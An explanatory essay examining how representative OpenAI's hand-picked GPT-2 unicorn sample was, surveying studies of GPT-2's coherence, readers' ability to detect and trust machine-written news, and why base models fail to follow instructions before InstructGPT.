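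The remaining four pages are similar. In a continuation of a page about soldiers, a Captain Dall is born in 1829 "during the Revolution", joins the army in 1836 at the age of six or seven, and is eventually promoted from captain to second lieutenant, which is a lower rank. A guide to Pac-Man adds a yellow ghost called Buster, who hides in a room that the player opens with the space bar. In advice on file permissions, the settings change back and forth with every connection. A menswear post is the most coherent, and its strangest remark is about wearing shoes "in these sneakers".

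These texts have much the same strengths and weaknesses as the unicorn story. The style is right and the sentences are mostly fine, but details clash within a few lines. OpenAI's selection therefore can't have hidden a completely different kind of writing. However, the unicorn story follows one character and one discovery through nine paragraphs, whereas a cake recipe could turn into something about kittens within 128 tokens.

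### Two million texts and no ratings

The raw samples that OpenAI posted with its code on GitHub came from the full model. OpenAI generated them without a prompt, so the model also determined their subjects. Readers can use them to judge whether a text is internally consistent, but not whether GPT-2's output stays consistent with a user's prompt.

OpenAI was more cautious in its notes on the code than in its announcement. In a version copied on GitHub as *gpt 2*, it warns that the models are "often incoherent or inaccurate in subtle ways".

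The much larger dataset of May 2019 contained two million texts from the four sizes of GPT-2, plus smaller sets for testing. Half of the two million were sampled from the whole vocabulary and half with k = 40. OpenAI also included 250,000 human-written documents from WebText for comparison.

OpenAI's programs for detecting machine-written text were about 95% accurate on text sampled with k = 40. On text sampled from the whole vocabulary, their accuracy ranged from the mid-70s to the high 80s, depending on the size of the model. But sampling from the whole vocabulary also produced the cattle that say "Lunch, marge". These figures don't measure coherence, since text can evidently make more sense to a person and still be easier for a program to detect.

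OpenAI did not include any human ratings. Even a small number would have improved on the estimate from the labels. If someone had drawn 200 texts at random from the full model's file and judged about half of them acceptable, the margin of error would have been around plus or minus seven percentage points. By comparison, the unicorn label gives a range of 0.3% to 34%. The rater would also have had to write down what "acceptable" meant, which would have been useful.

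### A test prompted by the unicorn story

*Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) cites the unicorn story as an example of GPT-2's impressive samples and points out that nobody had studied GPT-2's writing in detail. See and colleagues set out to do this, but they tested only the smallest model, with 117 million parameters, because OpenAI had not yet released the larger ones. It was less than a tenth the size of the model that wrote the unicorn story.

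They also trained GPT-2 further on stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to short prompts. They compared it with the Fusion Model, which Fan, Lewis and Dauphin had designed to write stories that stay relevant to their prompts. The Fusion Model had about twice as many parameters as GPT-2 but had been trained on far less text.

Two of the tests measured whether the models could recognize coherence in human-written stories. In the first, See and colleagues took 1,000 human stories and paired each with its real prompt and nine others. A model passed if it gave the story a higher probability after the real prompt than after any of the others. In the second, they took the first 15 sentences of a story and made 14 copies, each with one pair of neighboring sentences swapped. A model failed if it gave any copy a higher probability than the original.

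| Measure | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | Fusion Model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the story to its real prompt | 80.16% | 39.8% | 10% |
| Preferred a copy with swapped sentences | 2.17% | 3.44% | 93.33% |
| Perplexity on human stories (lower is better) | 31.54 | 37.54 | – |

GPT-2 won all three comparisons. The result on prompts is striking because the Fusion Model was designed to have an advantage there. See and colleagues took this result as support for OpenAI's claim that GPT-2 adapts to the text it is given. But a model that scores someone else's story higher when its sentences are in order may still write a muddled story. Giving a one-horned animal four horns is also a different kind of fault from swapping neighboring sentences.

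The researchers then had both models write 1,000 stories of 150 words at each of several values of k, and measured the results automatically. GPT-2 again stayed closer to its prompts, sometimes too close. When k was below 100, as in OpenAI's setting of 40, it generally copied far more of the prompt's wording than human writers did. One prompt proposed that saying "long live the queen" really extends the queen's life. With k = 10, GPT-2 kept mentioning the queen, so the passage would score well on a measure that counts shared words. But it lost track of who she was, and had her explain that "this queen" was the reason she was not being allowed to die.

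GPT-2's extra training text did little to reduce repetition. See and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of different words in a story by its total number of words. Human stories scored 60.0%, or about 90 different words in a 150-word story. With k = 10, the Fusion Model scored 42.4%, or about 64 different words, and GPT-2 scored only slightly higher. With k = 2, GPT-2 produced a man who had "always been a strong man" in one sentence after another.

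Both models came close to human levels on this measure when k was as large as the vocabulary, so the repetition came mostly from how the program picked words. See and colleagues warn that at high k the texts still lacked common sense and coherence over several sentences. In their example with k = 1000, a plane sits idle at "3:26 PM on a Thursday night".

None of their measures would have detected that. They didn't ask people to rate the stories, though they acknowledge that human judgment was the only reliable way to assess overall quality.

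### Readers who marked every error

In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021), Dou, Forbes and colleagues used human readers and included the full GPT-2. They gave each model the first sentence of a news article from January 2020 and had it write a paragraph of 80 to 145 words. They generated a new paragraph only if the first did not finish a sentence within that length, so they did not select for quality. Readers did not know whether a paragraph came from a model or the original article.

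The readers were paid online workers who had scored at least 90 out of 100 in a training course. They highlighted each problem, chose one of ten labels, rated its severity from one to three and explained what was wrong. Five labels covered the language: bad grammar, repetition, incoherence, straying from the prompt and self-contradiction. Three covered mistakes in arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense. The last two covered technical jargon and claims that a reader would need to look up, which were difficulties but not necessarily errors.

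Several faults in the unicorn story fit these labels. The four horns would count as self-contradiction, and the people who lived in South America before humans did would count as a failure of common sense. "Fairly regular English" would count as straying from the prompt, because the researchers used that label both for text that ignores the prompt and for text that contradicts it.

Ten people read almost every paragraph because a single reader missed most of the errors. On average, one reader marked only 9% of the text that the other nine combined had marked as self-contradictory. The table gives the totals for paragraphs generated with the same settings and for the human originals. Grover has the same design and size as the full GPT-2 but was trained on news. GPT-3 is the much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020.

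| Source | Paragraphs | Readings | Marks | Marks per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 81 | 809 | 3,694 | 4.6 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 81 | 806 | 3,087 | 3.8 |
| Grover, 1.5 billion | 80 | 796 | 3,006 | 3.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 206 | 2,055 | 6,234 | 3.0 |
| Human journalists | 79 | 789 | 2,296 | 2.9 |

The real gap between the full GPT-2 and the journalists was probably much wider than 3.8 to 2.9. The totals include jargon and claims to look up, which readers marked most often in human writing, and many of the marks on human text were false alarms. One of the researchers checked 160 marks by hand, half on human articles and half on GPT-3 paragraphs from its best setting. From this they estimated that 48% of the errors marked in the GPT-3 text were real, against 9% in the human articles. They did not repeat the check for GPT-2, but they expected its marks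 to include fewer false alarms than GPT-3's.

Most kinds of error became less common as models grew, but the smallest GPT-2 contradicted itself less than most or all of the larger models. Dou and colleagues explain that its text was so often incoherent or off-topic that the model seldom made a clear point that it could later contradict.

The paper charts the full GPT-2's rate of self-contradiction but does not give the number. For GPT-3 at the same settings, it reports about 61 marks for self-contradiction per 50 paragraphs. Ten readers marked each paragraph, so that is about one mark for every eight readings. Several readers may have marked the same contradiction, so there may have been fewer separate contradictions than marks. Still, GPT-3 contradicted itself despite having over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

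In an annotated example paragraph from the full GPT-2, errors such as self-contradictions and straying from the prompt cover about two-thirds of the text. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the differences between models, so it may not be typical.

Dou and colleagues also used nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, which usually draws from a longer list of words than the k = 40 setting OpenAI used for the unicorn story. When they varied the settings for GPT-3, it strayed from the prompt more and repeated itself less with longer lists. If GPT-2 behaved the same way, it would probably have strayed less and repeated itself more at OpenAI's setting.

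The rates for single paragraphs probably understate how often GPT-2 would contradict itself in a text as long as the unicorn story, which is about three times the length of one of these paragraphs. A contradiction involves two statements, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of statements. Ten statements make 45 pairs, while thirty make 435. Most pairs are unrelated, but a longer text still has far more chances for a contradiction.

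## Whether readers noticed the errors

Dou and colleagues trained their readers to look for errors. Most people who came across the unicorn story in 2019 probably read it once, without looking for mistakes. If they saw its contradictions anyway, the story can't have misled them much about how well GPT-2 wrote.

### Skimming and close reading

Eleven days after OpenAI's announcement, Sarah Constantin argued in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences* (2019) that whether readers notice the errors depends on how closely they read. When she skimmed OpenAI's eight samples, she thought she would never have guessed that a machine wrote them. She found faults in half of them once she concentrated.

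In the unicorn story, she noticed that the unicorns have four horns and a unicorn ancestor. She also objected that "Ovid" has nothing to do with a horn. In the Legolas battle, the morning mist clears and the day turns to dusk within one sentence. In the Kennedy sample, scientists rebuild his brain with tissue from around his upper chest, and the size of a human brain is given as one and a half cubic centimeters, when a real one is nearly a thousand times larger. Her fourth example, from the text GPT-2 wrote about itself, is subtler: a sentence beginning "That is" should restate the sentence before it, but it makes a different claim.

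Constantin's explanation was that people recognize a style and its typical words without effort, but have to concentrate to check whether the sentences agree with each other. GPT-2 only had to get the style right to satisfy a reader who wasn't concentrating. She wrote that OpenAI had achieved "the ability to pass the Turing test against humans on autopilot". (In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person from their writing.) She quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thought a lot of human talk works the same way. Hanson said his typical student learns which words go together, but gets exam questions wrong when they require deeper understanding.

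She had also read some of the unselected completions in the technical paper. The one about Spanish history interested her, and she found it obviously absurd. Her attention drifted while she read the one about video games, and it looked fine to her. She attributed the difference to attention, but knowledge could explain it equally well, since someone who doesn't care about Pac-Man may not know how many ghosts it has.

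Another of her observations suggests that attention isn't enough to catch the errors. A few of her acquaintances couldn't find anything odd in the samples even when asked to look for flaws. They were presumably trying, so they must have lacked something else, such as practice or knowledge of the subject. But a commenter under her essay found GPT-2's text obviously incoherent, in a way that human writing online rarely is.

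All of this comes from one person's account of her own reading and some anecdotes. Constantin knew from the start that a machine had written the samples, so she could only guess what she would have missed otherwise.

### Readers who rated hand-picked news stories

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested GPT-2's writing on people who didn't know a machine had produced it. OpenAI gave them early access to the model, and Solaiman and colleagues published Kreps and McCain's first results in OpenAI's report on the release. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reports the full study. Brundage worked for OpenAI, though Kreps paid for the study from her own research funds.

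In the first experiment, the researchers had three sizes of GPT-2 continue the opening of a *New York Times* article about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. They recruited about 500 people for each size through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read either the real article or one of the generated ones and rated it very, somewhat, not very or not at all credible.

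The researchers showed only the best completions. According to one note in OpenAI's report, they generated 20 with each model and kept the three or four most readable. According to another, they kept the best two or three of 25. They therefore kept between 8% and 20%, which is about as selective as OpenAI's choice of one unicorn story in ten.

Readers found the selected stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. They found those from the two larger models credible about 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rating of the real article.

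These ratings are remarkable because the stories contained errors. According to the methodological appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, the researchers rejected stories with bad grammar, factual errors or sudden changes of subject. Its examples of factual errors include a congressman who chairs a nonexistent committee and the claim that "DPRK", the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. But both errors appear in the stories that readers saw, which the appendix also prints. In a third story from the same model, an ambassador speaks of "legitimate game-show celebrations" around a nuclear test.

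The larger models' stories were more fluent but often no more plausible. In one from the 774-million-parameter model, North Korea considers building a nuclear-powered submarine at Japan's request, and South Korea approves the export of ten ballistic missiles to North Korea. One from the full model renames the seized ship the *Maersk Alabama*, the name of an American ship that Somali pirates attacked in 2009.

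Every generated story began with the first sentence or first few sentences of a *Times* article, which gave it some of its credibility. A reader can also notice a mistake and still call a story "somewhat credible". But the unicorn story also opened with human-written text, and most of its readers had no more reason to check it than these readers did.

In Al Majalla's *Not Your Father's Bots*, Kreps and McCain wrote that people were about as willing to share the least credible generated story as the real one. They defended selecting the generated stories by hand by arguing that a propagandist would also have to throw out the nonsense.

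The second experiment was stricter. The researchers had the full GPT-2 write 20 completions for each of three news articles about migrants, and two people ranked them for grammar, style, factual accuracy and coherence. Only the top one was used, so this was twice as selective as the choice of the unicorn story. The winners still had obvious faults:

| Opening taken from | What the best of 20 completions contains | What is wrong |
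|---|---|---|
| Huffington Post | Tapachula is in "Chihuahua state", and Eric Holder is attorney general | Tapachula is in Chiapas, at the other end of Mexico, and Holder had left office in 2015, three years before the events |
| Associated Press | Migrants arrive in "the border town, Jalisco", and the article ends with the president of Ukraine | Jalisco is a state far from either border, and Ukraine has nothing to do with the story |
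| Fox News | A report on migrants is available to law enforcement "inside NASA" | NASA is the space agency |

The 1,506 readers in this experiment saw a real article, a generated one, or a generated one with a warning that it might be false. Kreps and colleagues found that readers' politics affected how credible they found a story, and that reading it did little to change their views on policy. People with a college degree and people who read news online every day were less likely to believe the stories.

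According to the study's abstract, people are "largely incapable of distinguishing between AI- and human-generated text". The two experiments can't show this, because readers were asked whether a story was credible and never who had written it. About a quarter of readers doubted the real *Times* article as well.

### The same ship without anyone choosing

In October 2019, the researchers repeated the ship experiment without hand-picking the stories. This is the closest anyone came to measuring how cherry-picking affected readers' opinion of GPT-2. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of the *Times* article, and the researchers picked 200 of them at random. About 200 people rated each model, and each read a different story.

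A short program first cleaned up the texts. It deleted advertisements, subscription invitations, any unfinished last line, and everything after GPT-2's end-of-document marker, but it kept every story regardless of quality.

Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear their story was, each from 1 to 4. The three ratings add up to between 3 and 12, and the researchers rescaled this total to run from 1 to 10, which is the same as subtracting 2. The last column of the table adds the 2 back and divides by 3 to give the average rating per question.

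| Model | Selected stories: rated credible | Unselected stories: mean score, 1 to 10 | Unselected stories: average answer, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | About 66% | 6.07 | 2.69 |
| 774 million | About 75% | 6.72 | 2.91 |
| 1.5 billion | About 75% | 6.91 | 2.97 |

An average of 2.97 means that a typical reader found a typical story from the full GPT-2 "somewhat" believable, accurate and clear. The two experiments used different measures, so nobody can subtract one column from another to get the effect of selection. But the averages do set a limit on it. Let f be the share of answers in the upper half of the scale, a 3 or a 4. The average is highest if all of those are 4 and all the others are 2, so

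average ≤ 4f + 2(1 − f) = 2 + 2f

An average of 2.97 means that at least 48% of the answers about the full model's stories were favorable even without selection, and the share was probably higher. If the 75% for selected stories is roughly comparable, choosing the best ones raised GPT-2's credibility by at most about 27 percentage points. That is a real effect, but much smaller than one would expect if the usual output were gibberish that readers could recognize.

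Selection seems to have mattered more for the comparison between models. The full model scored barely higher on average than the 774-million-parameter model, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Solaiman and colleagues thought the full model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories, because 19 readers gave it a perfect score and only 14 gave one to the smaller model. A gap of five readers in 200 could easily be chance, but if they are right, showing only the best samples makes a larger model look like a bigger advance than it is.

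Some readers noticed the errors. One reader of the smallest model's text complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Another pointed out that a story had left the United States off the UN Security Council, and a third said a story "contradicted itself many times". Many said they couldn't follow a logical thread. Others praised the research, the sources or the "specifics and quotes". Several suspected fake news, but none of them said they thought the writer wasn't human.

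Readers also tended to explain errors away. Solaiman and colleagues reported that people who noticed an inaccuracy or a lack of sources often still called the story credible because it sounded plausible. One reader wrote that "all bets are off" with Donald Trump as president. This complicates Constantin's account, since these people had read closely enough to see a problem but disregarded it. A reader of the unicorn story could likewise notice the four horns and assume the journalist had made a mistake.

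### Readers who knew that some texts came from a machine

Other researchers told people that some of the texts were machine-written and asked them to say which. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, guessing gives 50%. If a reader really recognizes a share d of the texts and guesses at the rest,

accuracy = d + (1 − d) / 2

so d is twice the accuracy minus one. An accuracy of 75% means that the reader recognized only half of the texts. (This is a simplification, since a reader can also be confidently wrong.)

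*Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of choosing tokens with the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. One was top-k sampling with k = 40, the setting used for the unicorn story. The study didn't select the model's texts for quality. Readers first saw 16 tokens of a text and guessed whether a human or the model wrote it. The excerpt then doubled in length, and they guessed again, until they had seen all 192 tokens. The study used 150 human excerpts and 50 generated by each method.

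Workers from Mechanical Turk gave 900 judgments and were correct about half the time, even with the full excerpt. When they were confident, they said "human" in over 70% of cases. The researchers then went through ten examples with university students as a group. The students were correct 71.4% of the time on the longest excerpts, and the best of them reached 85% or more. The examples may have helped a lot, but the students may also have tried harder than people working for small payments.

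The table shows the students' accuracy by method, alongside that of a program the researchers built from BERT, a language model designed to analyze text.

| Method | Students | Share recognized, by the formula above | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 64% | 28% | 88% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.96 | 77% | 54% | 81% |
| Pure sampling | 71% | 42% | 79% |

OpenAI's setting, top-k sampling, produced the text that was hardest for people to recognize as machine-written and easiest for the program. Top-k sampling makes nonsense, which people notice, rarer. But it also makes common words too frequent, which a program can detect by counting them but a reader can't perceive. The students gave only 475 judgments, or about 80 for each method's machine-written texts, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Ippolito and colleagues regarded text from nucleus and pure sampling as equally hard for people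 to recognize.

The choice of k = 40 therefore probably made the unicorn story more convincing to readers, apart from any advantage it gained by being picked from ten samples. The story's length may have made it less convincing, because the students judged longer excerpts more accurately, and the story is more than twice as long as the longest excerpts they read.

Software can also help readers spot generated text. Solaiman and colleagues describe GLTR, a program that highlights unexpected words. In its developers' tests, it raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. Ippolito and colleagues doubted that the method would keep working as generated text lost its statistical oddities.

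### What untrained readers looked at

*All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested the full GPT-2 and its successor, GPT-3, on a larger group of readers. The researchers recruited 780 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each person five texts of at least 100 words, for 3,900 judgments in total. They gave each model three human-written examples before generating a text. They replaced a few stories that copied one of those examples, but otherwise didn't hand-pick the output.

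Readers of GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, and readers of GPT-3 49.9%. Each person read five texts, so readers of GPT-2 got about 2.9 right on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

| Kind of text | GPT-2: accuracy | GPT-2: machine texts caught | GPT-3: accuracy | GPT-3: machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 56% | 48% | 36% |
| Local news | 57% | 47% | 51% | 37% |
| Recipes | 55% | 40% | 50% | 34% |

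Readers' judgments of recipes weren't significantly better than chance, and 60% of GPT-2's recipes in this experiment passed as human. Readers would presumably have done better if they had tried to follow the recipes, since GPT-2's cake recipes in the technical paper were useless to a cook.

Clark and colleagues also asked readers to explain their answers, and sorted 150 explanations from people who had judged GPT-3. Nearly half of the reasons were about form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter were about content. This supports Constantin's idea that people judge style first. The reasons also conflicted, since some readers took a spelling mistake as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person.

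The researchers then recruited another 1,170 people and tried three kinds of brief training on them. The most effective was practice on three texts, with the right answer and an explanation after each. It doubled the share of reasons that concerned content to 50%, but raised accuracy with GPT-3's texts only to 55%. Paying attention to content evidently wasn't enough to recognize GPT-3. Constantin's distinction between skimming and concentrating may have fitted GPT-2 better, since GPT-2 made cruder and more frequent errors.

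Readers have continued to trust articles written by more recent AI. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) asked people to rate how much they trusted false news articles about climate change, gender and vaccines. On the whole they trusted AI-written and human-written articles equally, but they trusted the AI's articles more when the subject was opposition to vaccines. Since all the articles were false, trust in either kind was misplaced. The study measured trust rather than the ability to recognize machine-written text, so it is closer to the work of Kreps and McCain than to that of Clark and colleagues.

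### The question nobody asked

None of these experiments measured whether people who saw the unicorn story overestimated how well GPT-2 usually wrote. Readers judged only the texts they were shown and were not asked to predict the quality of others. A reader could miss every contradiction in the story and still correctly assume that most of the model's output was worse.

In 2019, researchers could easily have tested how the "10 tries" label affected readers' expectations of GPT-2. One group would have read the unicorn story with the label, a second the story without it, and a third a completion drawn at random. Each group would then have estimated how many of GPT-2's next ten unicorn stories would be as good as the published one. If OpenAI chose the best of ten, the right answer is about one. If the second group's estimate had been higher than the first's, the difference would have shown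 how much news outlets raised readers' expectations by leaving out the number of tries.

The only hint about people's expectations comes from Clark and colleagues, and it suggests the opposite. In most of their comments, the readers in that study underestimated what language models could write, and one was sure that AI "usually" has terrible grammar. But these readers were judging GPT-3, and the researchers didn't ask whether they had heard of the unicorn story.

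## Whether a good continuation shows that a model does what its user wants

Someone at OpenAI wrote the opening of a news report about talking unicorns, and GPT-2 wrote the rest. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict text, and it produced a news report because web pages that begin like the prompt usually continue as news reports. The story therefore doesn't show that GPT-2 did what people asked, though even a reader who caught every contradiction in it could take it that way.

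### Which kind of page a prompt could come from

The likelihood of a completion is the probability the model assigns to it given the prompt. User intent is what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. GPT-2's training did not measure intent, so a likely completion is what the user wanted only when pages that start like the prompt tend to continue the way the user hopes.

It helps to sort the possible completions by the kind of page they would belong to. The probability of a completion is then a sum with one term for each kind:

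p(completion | prompt) = Σ p(kind | prompt) × p(completion | prompt, kind)

How well the model writes, say, a news report affects only p(completion | prompt, kind). Whether it writes a news report at all depends on p(kind | prompt), which is high if the prompt looks like the start of one. Suppose that one user types the unicorn opening and another types an instruction, "Write a news report about unicorns that speak English". (The numbers are invented.)

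| Kind of page | After the unicorn opening | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| List of writing exercises | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Forum discussion | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Both users want a news report. The one who typed the opening gets it nine times out of ten, and the one who typed the instruction gets it one time in ten, although the model writes news reports equally well in both cases. Someone who saw only completions of the opening would learn how well the model writes news, but not whether it writes news when asked.

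Radford and colleagues wrote that a general system must account for the task as well as the input (p(output | input, task)). They expected the text itself to indicate the task, because people on the web often demonstrate tasks without meaning to. In WebText, for example, they found writers who quoted a sentence in French and then explained it in English. A model that predicts such pages well has to learn some translation, but it will translate only after text that resembles those pages.

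### Where OpenAI's own samples left the request behind

The prompt for the Civil War essay asks for a description of the reasons for the war, as a homework assignment. GPT-2's completion starts with the byline "By Donny Ferguson" and reads like an opinion column. Its narrator argues with the reader, complains that one wing of the Republican Party has hijacked the rest, and reflects on how people see the Confederate flag. The essay mentions a few reasons for the war, including slavery, the power of the federal government and the South's fear of missing the Industrial Revolution, but a teacher would have to search for them. The teacher would also have to correct a quotation that the essay credits to Thomas Jefferson in 1791, which John Adams actually wrote in 1798.

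The commenter on Slate Star Codex thought the word "homework" had made GPT-2 write like a pupil. But the byline and party politics fit a columnist better. Few web pages show a teacher's assignment followed directly by a pupil's answer, so GPT-2 was unlikely to continue the prompt that way.

The Kennedy prompt is more explicit about what its writer wanted. After explaining that engineers have put the dead president's rebuilt brain into a robot, it ends by introducing a transcript of his acceptance speech. GPT-2 wrote two paragraphs of speech, closed the quotation marks and continued in the voice of a journalist. The journalist has exchanged emails with a Dr. Robert Wood, identifies him with the help of Wikipedia, and prints his three numbered points on how scientists reconstructed the brain. This article makes up nearly half of the completion. It is a reasonable prediction, since the prompt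 reads like an article and articles usually continue after a quoted speech. But the prompt's writer had announced a transcript, which wouldn't include a reporter's correspondence.

The sample took 25 tries. Either none of the other 24 was a better speech, or whoever chose this one didn't mind the article.

In the Miley Cyrus sample, the user supplied one sentence about the singer shoplifting from a clothing store. GPT-2 continued it in the format of a tabloid web page, including the line "Scroll down for video". A photo caption then repeats the user's sentence word for word and adds "(pictured)", and another repeats GPT-2's own sentence about the singer's hoodie. There is no video or picture. These three lines and the repeated sentence take up more than a third of the text. Repetition is usually a fault in a language model, but tabloid sites do repeat a story's sentences in their captions,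 so GPT-2 was predicting its training data well here, even though a user who wanted a story would delete those lines.

OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it is given, and said that users could get continuations on a topic of their choosing. All three samples fit that description. OpenAI did not claim that the model followed instructions. Later in the post, however, it described language models as "increasingly easy to steer", which a reader could easily take to mean that they do as they are told. The unicorn story was one of the least likely of the eight samples to correct this impression, because its user had asked only for more of the same.

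### What a hint was worth

GPT-2's score on LAMBADA, reported in the technical paper, gives an idea of how much the model lost by predicting text when the user wanted something more specific. The testers wanted the final word of a sentence, but most of GPT-2's wrong answers were decent predictions of the next word that could have continued the sentence but not ended it.

When Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words, accuracy rose from 52.66% to 63.24%. The filter removed about 22% of the errors without changing any of the model's parameters, so GPT-2 could evidently already pick out many of the right words. It lacked the information that the sentence was about to end. The researchers knew what the test was for and put that information into the filter.

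The other result is about summaries of news articles. Web users often write "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief summary of a long text. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:" to the end of each article, had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens, and kept the first three generated sentences as the summary. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

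| Summary | Average ROUGE score |
|---|---|
| Best trained system at the time | 32.75 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 without the hint | 15.03 |

Removing the hint lowered GPT-2's score by 6.4 points. Without it, a summary is only one of many things that could follow a news article, including more of the article or whatever comes next on the page. Radford and colleagues presented the drop as evidence that ordinary words can trigger a particular behavior in a language model, and it is good evidence of that. It also shows that GPT-2 was noticeably worse at summarizing when nothing in the text indicated that a summary was wanted.

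Even with the hint, GPT-2 scored only slightly better than three sentences picked at random, so making the task clear could not make up for a lack of skill. A poor completion can come from an unclear task or a lack of skill, and it is often impossible to tell which from a single sample.

### Requests that got more requests

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), language researchers Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two people on separate islands. It learns to predict their messages so well that it can stand in for one of them. Then the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus could not help, because it has only ever seen the form of messages and has no idea what a bear or a stick is. They also gave the plea for help to GPT-2, which continued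 it fluently but offered no usable advice.

They concluded that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. GPT-2's failure is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because it has a simpler explanation. On the web, cries for help about a bear appear mostly in stories and jokes, where good advice rarely comes next. A model could have learned plenty about bears and still give a poor answer, so we can't tell from this prompt alone whether GPT-2 had.

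The much larger GPT-3 had the same trouble with plain requests. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it responds with four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing the pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage". A webpage with one such request could well be a list of them.

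David Wilson, a blogger with early access to GPT-3, had run into this more than a year earlier. In *Conversations with an AI* (Wilson, 2020), he typed "Write a poem about a sunset" and got an indignant monologue about having to write one. When he added "please", he got a short poem. A second run of the polite version opened with a witty line about poets who need only a polite request, then became a muddle about a memorial service and a TED talk. Wilson admitted that he might have been tempted to stop after the opening line if he had wanted to dazzle his readers. He concluded that it is more useful to think of a prompt as asking the model what the words remind it of than as giving it a command.

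His experiment also shows how selection can hide the problem. If he had published only the short poem, even with the number of tries, readers would have seen a polite request followed by a poem, and would naturally have assumed that such a request reliably produced one.

### Can a better prompt close the gap?

A skilled user can often word a prompt so that the text they want is the likely continuation. In a talk to software developers, Karpathy (2023), an AI researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of asking a base model to write a poem about bread and cheese. The model may respond with more questions, but if the user types "Here is a poem about bread and cheese", the natural continuation is the poem. The user can also write out several questions with good answers and put the real question at the end. Karpathy said that it was even possible to turn a base model into an assistant by making the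 prompt look like a conversation with an assistant, but that this was not very reliable.

Failed requests can be misleading, because a model that ignores an instruction may do the same job well if the user phrases it as the start of a document. On this view, whoever wrote the unicorn prompt knew how to use a base model and deserves some of the credit for the story. By the same reasoning, a user without that skill would have had worse results.

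*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared OpenAI's new model, InstructGPT, with GPT-3. To avoid comparing InstructGPT only with a badly prompted GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour competing to find text that would put GPT-3 into an "instruction-following" mode when placed before the user's request. The winning text helped GPT-3 considerably, but people still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

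### InstructGPT and the attempt to train for intent

Ouyang and colleagues called the language-modelling objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is different from following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely". They listed GPT-2 among the models trained with this objective. Making a model bigger would not in itself remove the mismatch, because a bigger model is better at predicting web pages.

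Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had already explained why likelihood is a poor substitute for quality. Training for likelihood rewards a model for imitating bad human writing as well as good. It also does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. The four horns that GPT-2 gave its unicorns are an important error.

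To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people, called labelers, and worked in three steps:

1. The labelers wrote good responses to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 further on these examples. They had about 13,000 training prompts for this step.
2. The model generated between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the labelers ranked them. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score for how much a labeler would like it.
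3. The researchers trained the language model to get high scores from the reward model, using another 31,000 prompts. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Only comparisons matter to the reward model's training. If it gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the probability it implies that a labeler prefers the one with score r₁ is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two outputs have equal scores, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring output to about 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities match the labelers' choices.

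Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT's output contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's, in 21% of cases against 41%.

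The comparison could have been unfair to GPT-3, since many of the test prompts came from people who wrote instructions for early versions of InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated it with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly. The second test is more relevant to GPT-2 because many of those customers presumably wrote openings for the model to continue, as OpenAI had done with the unicorns. The labelers' guidelines required them to work out what the user wanted, whether the user stated a task outright, demonstrated it with examples, or implied it by giving the start of a story.

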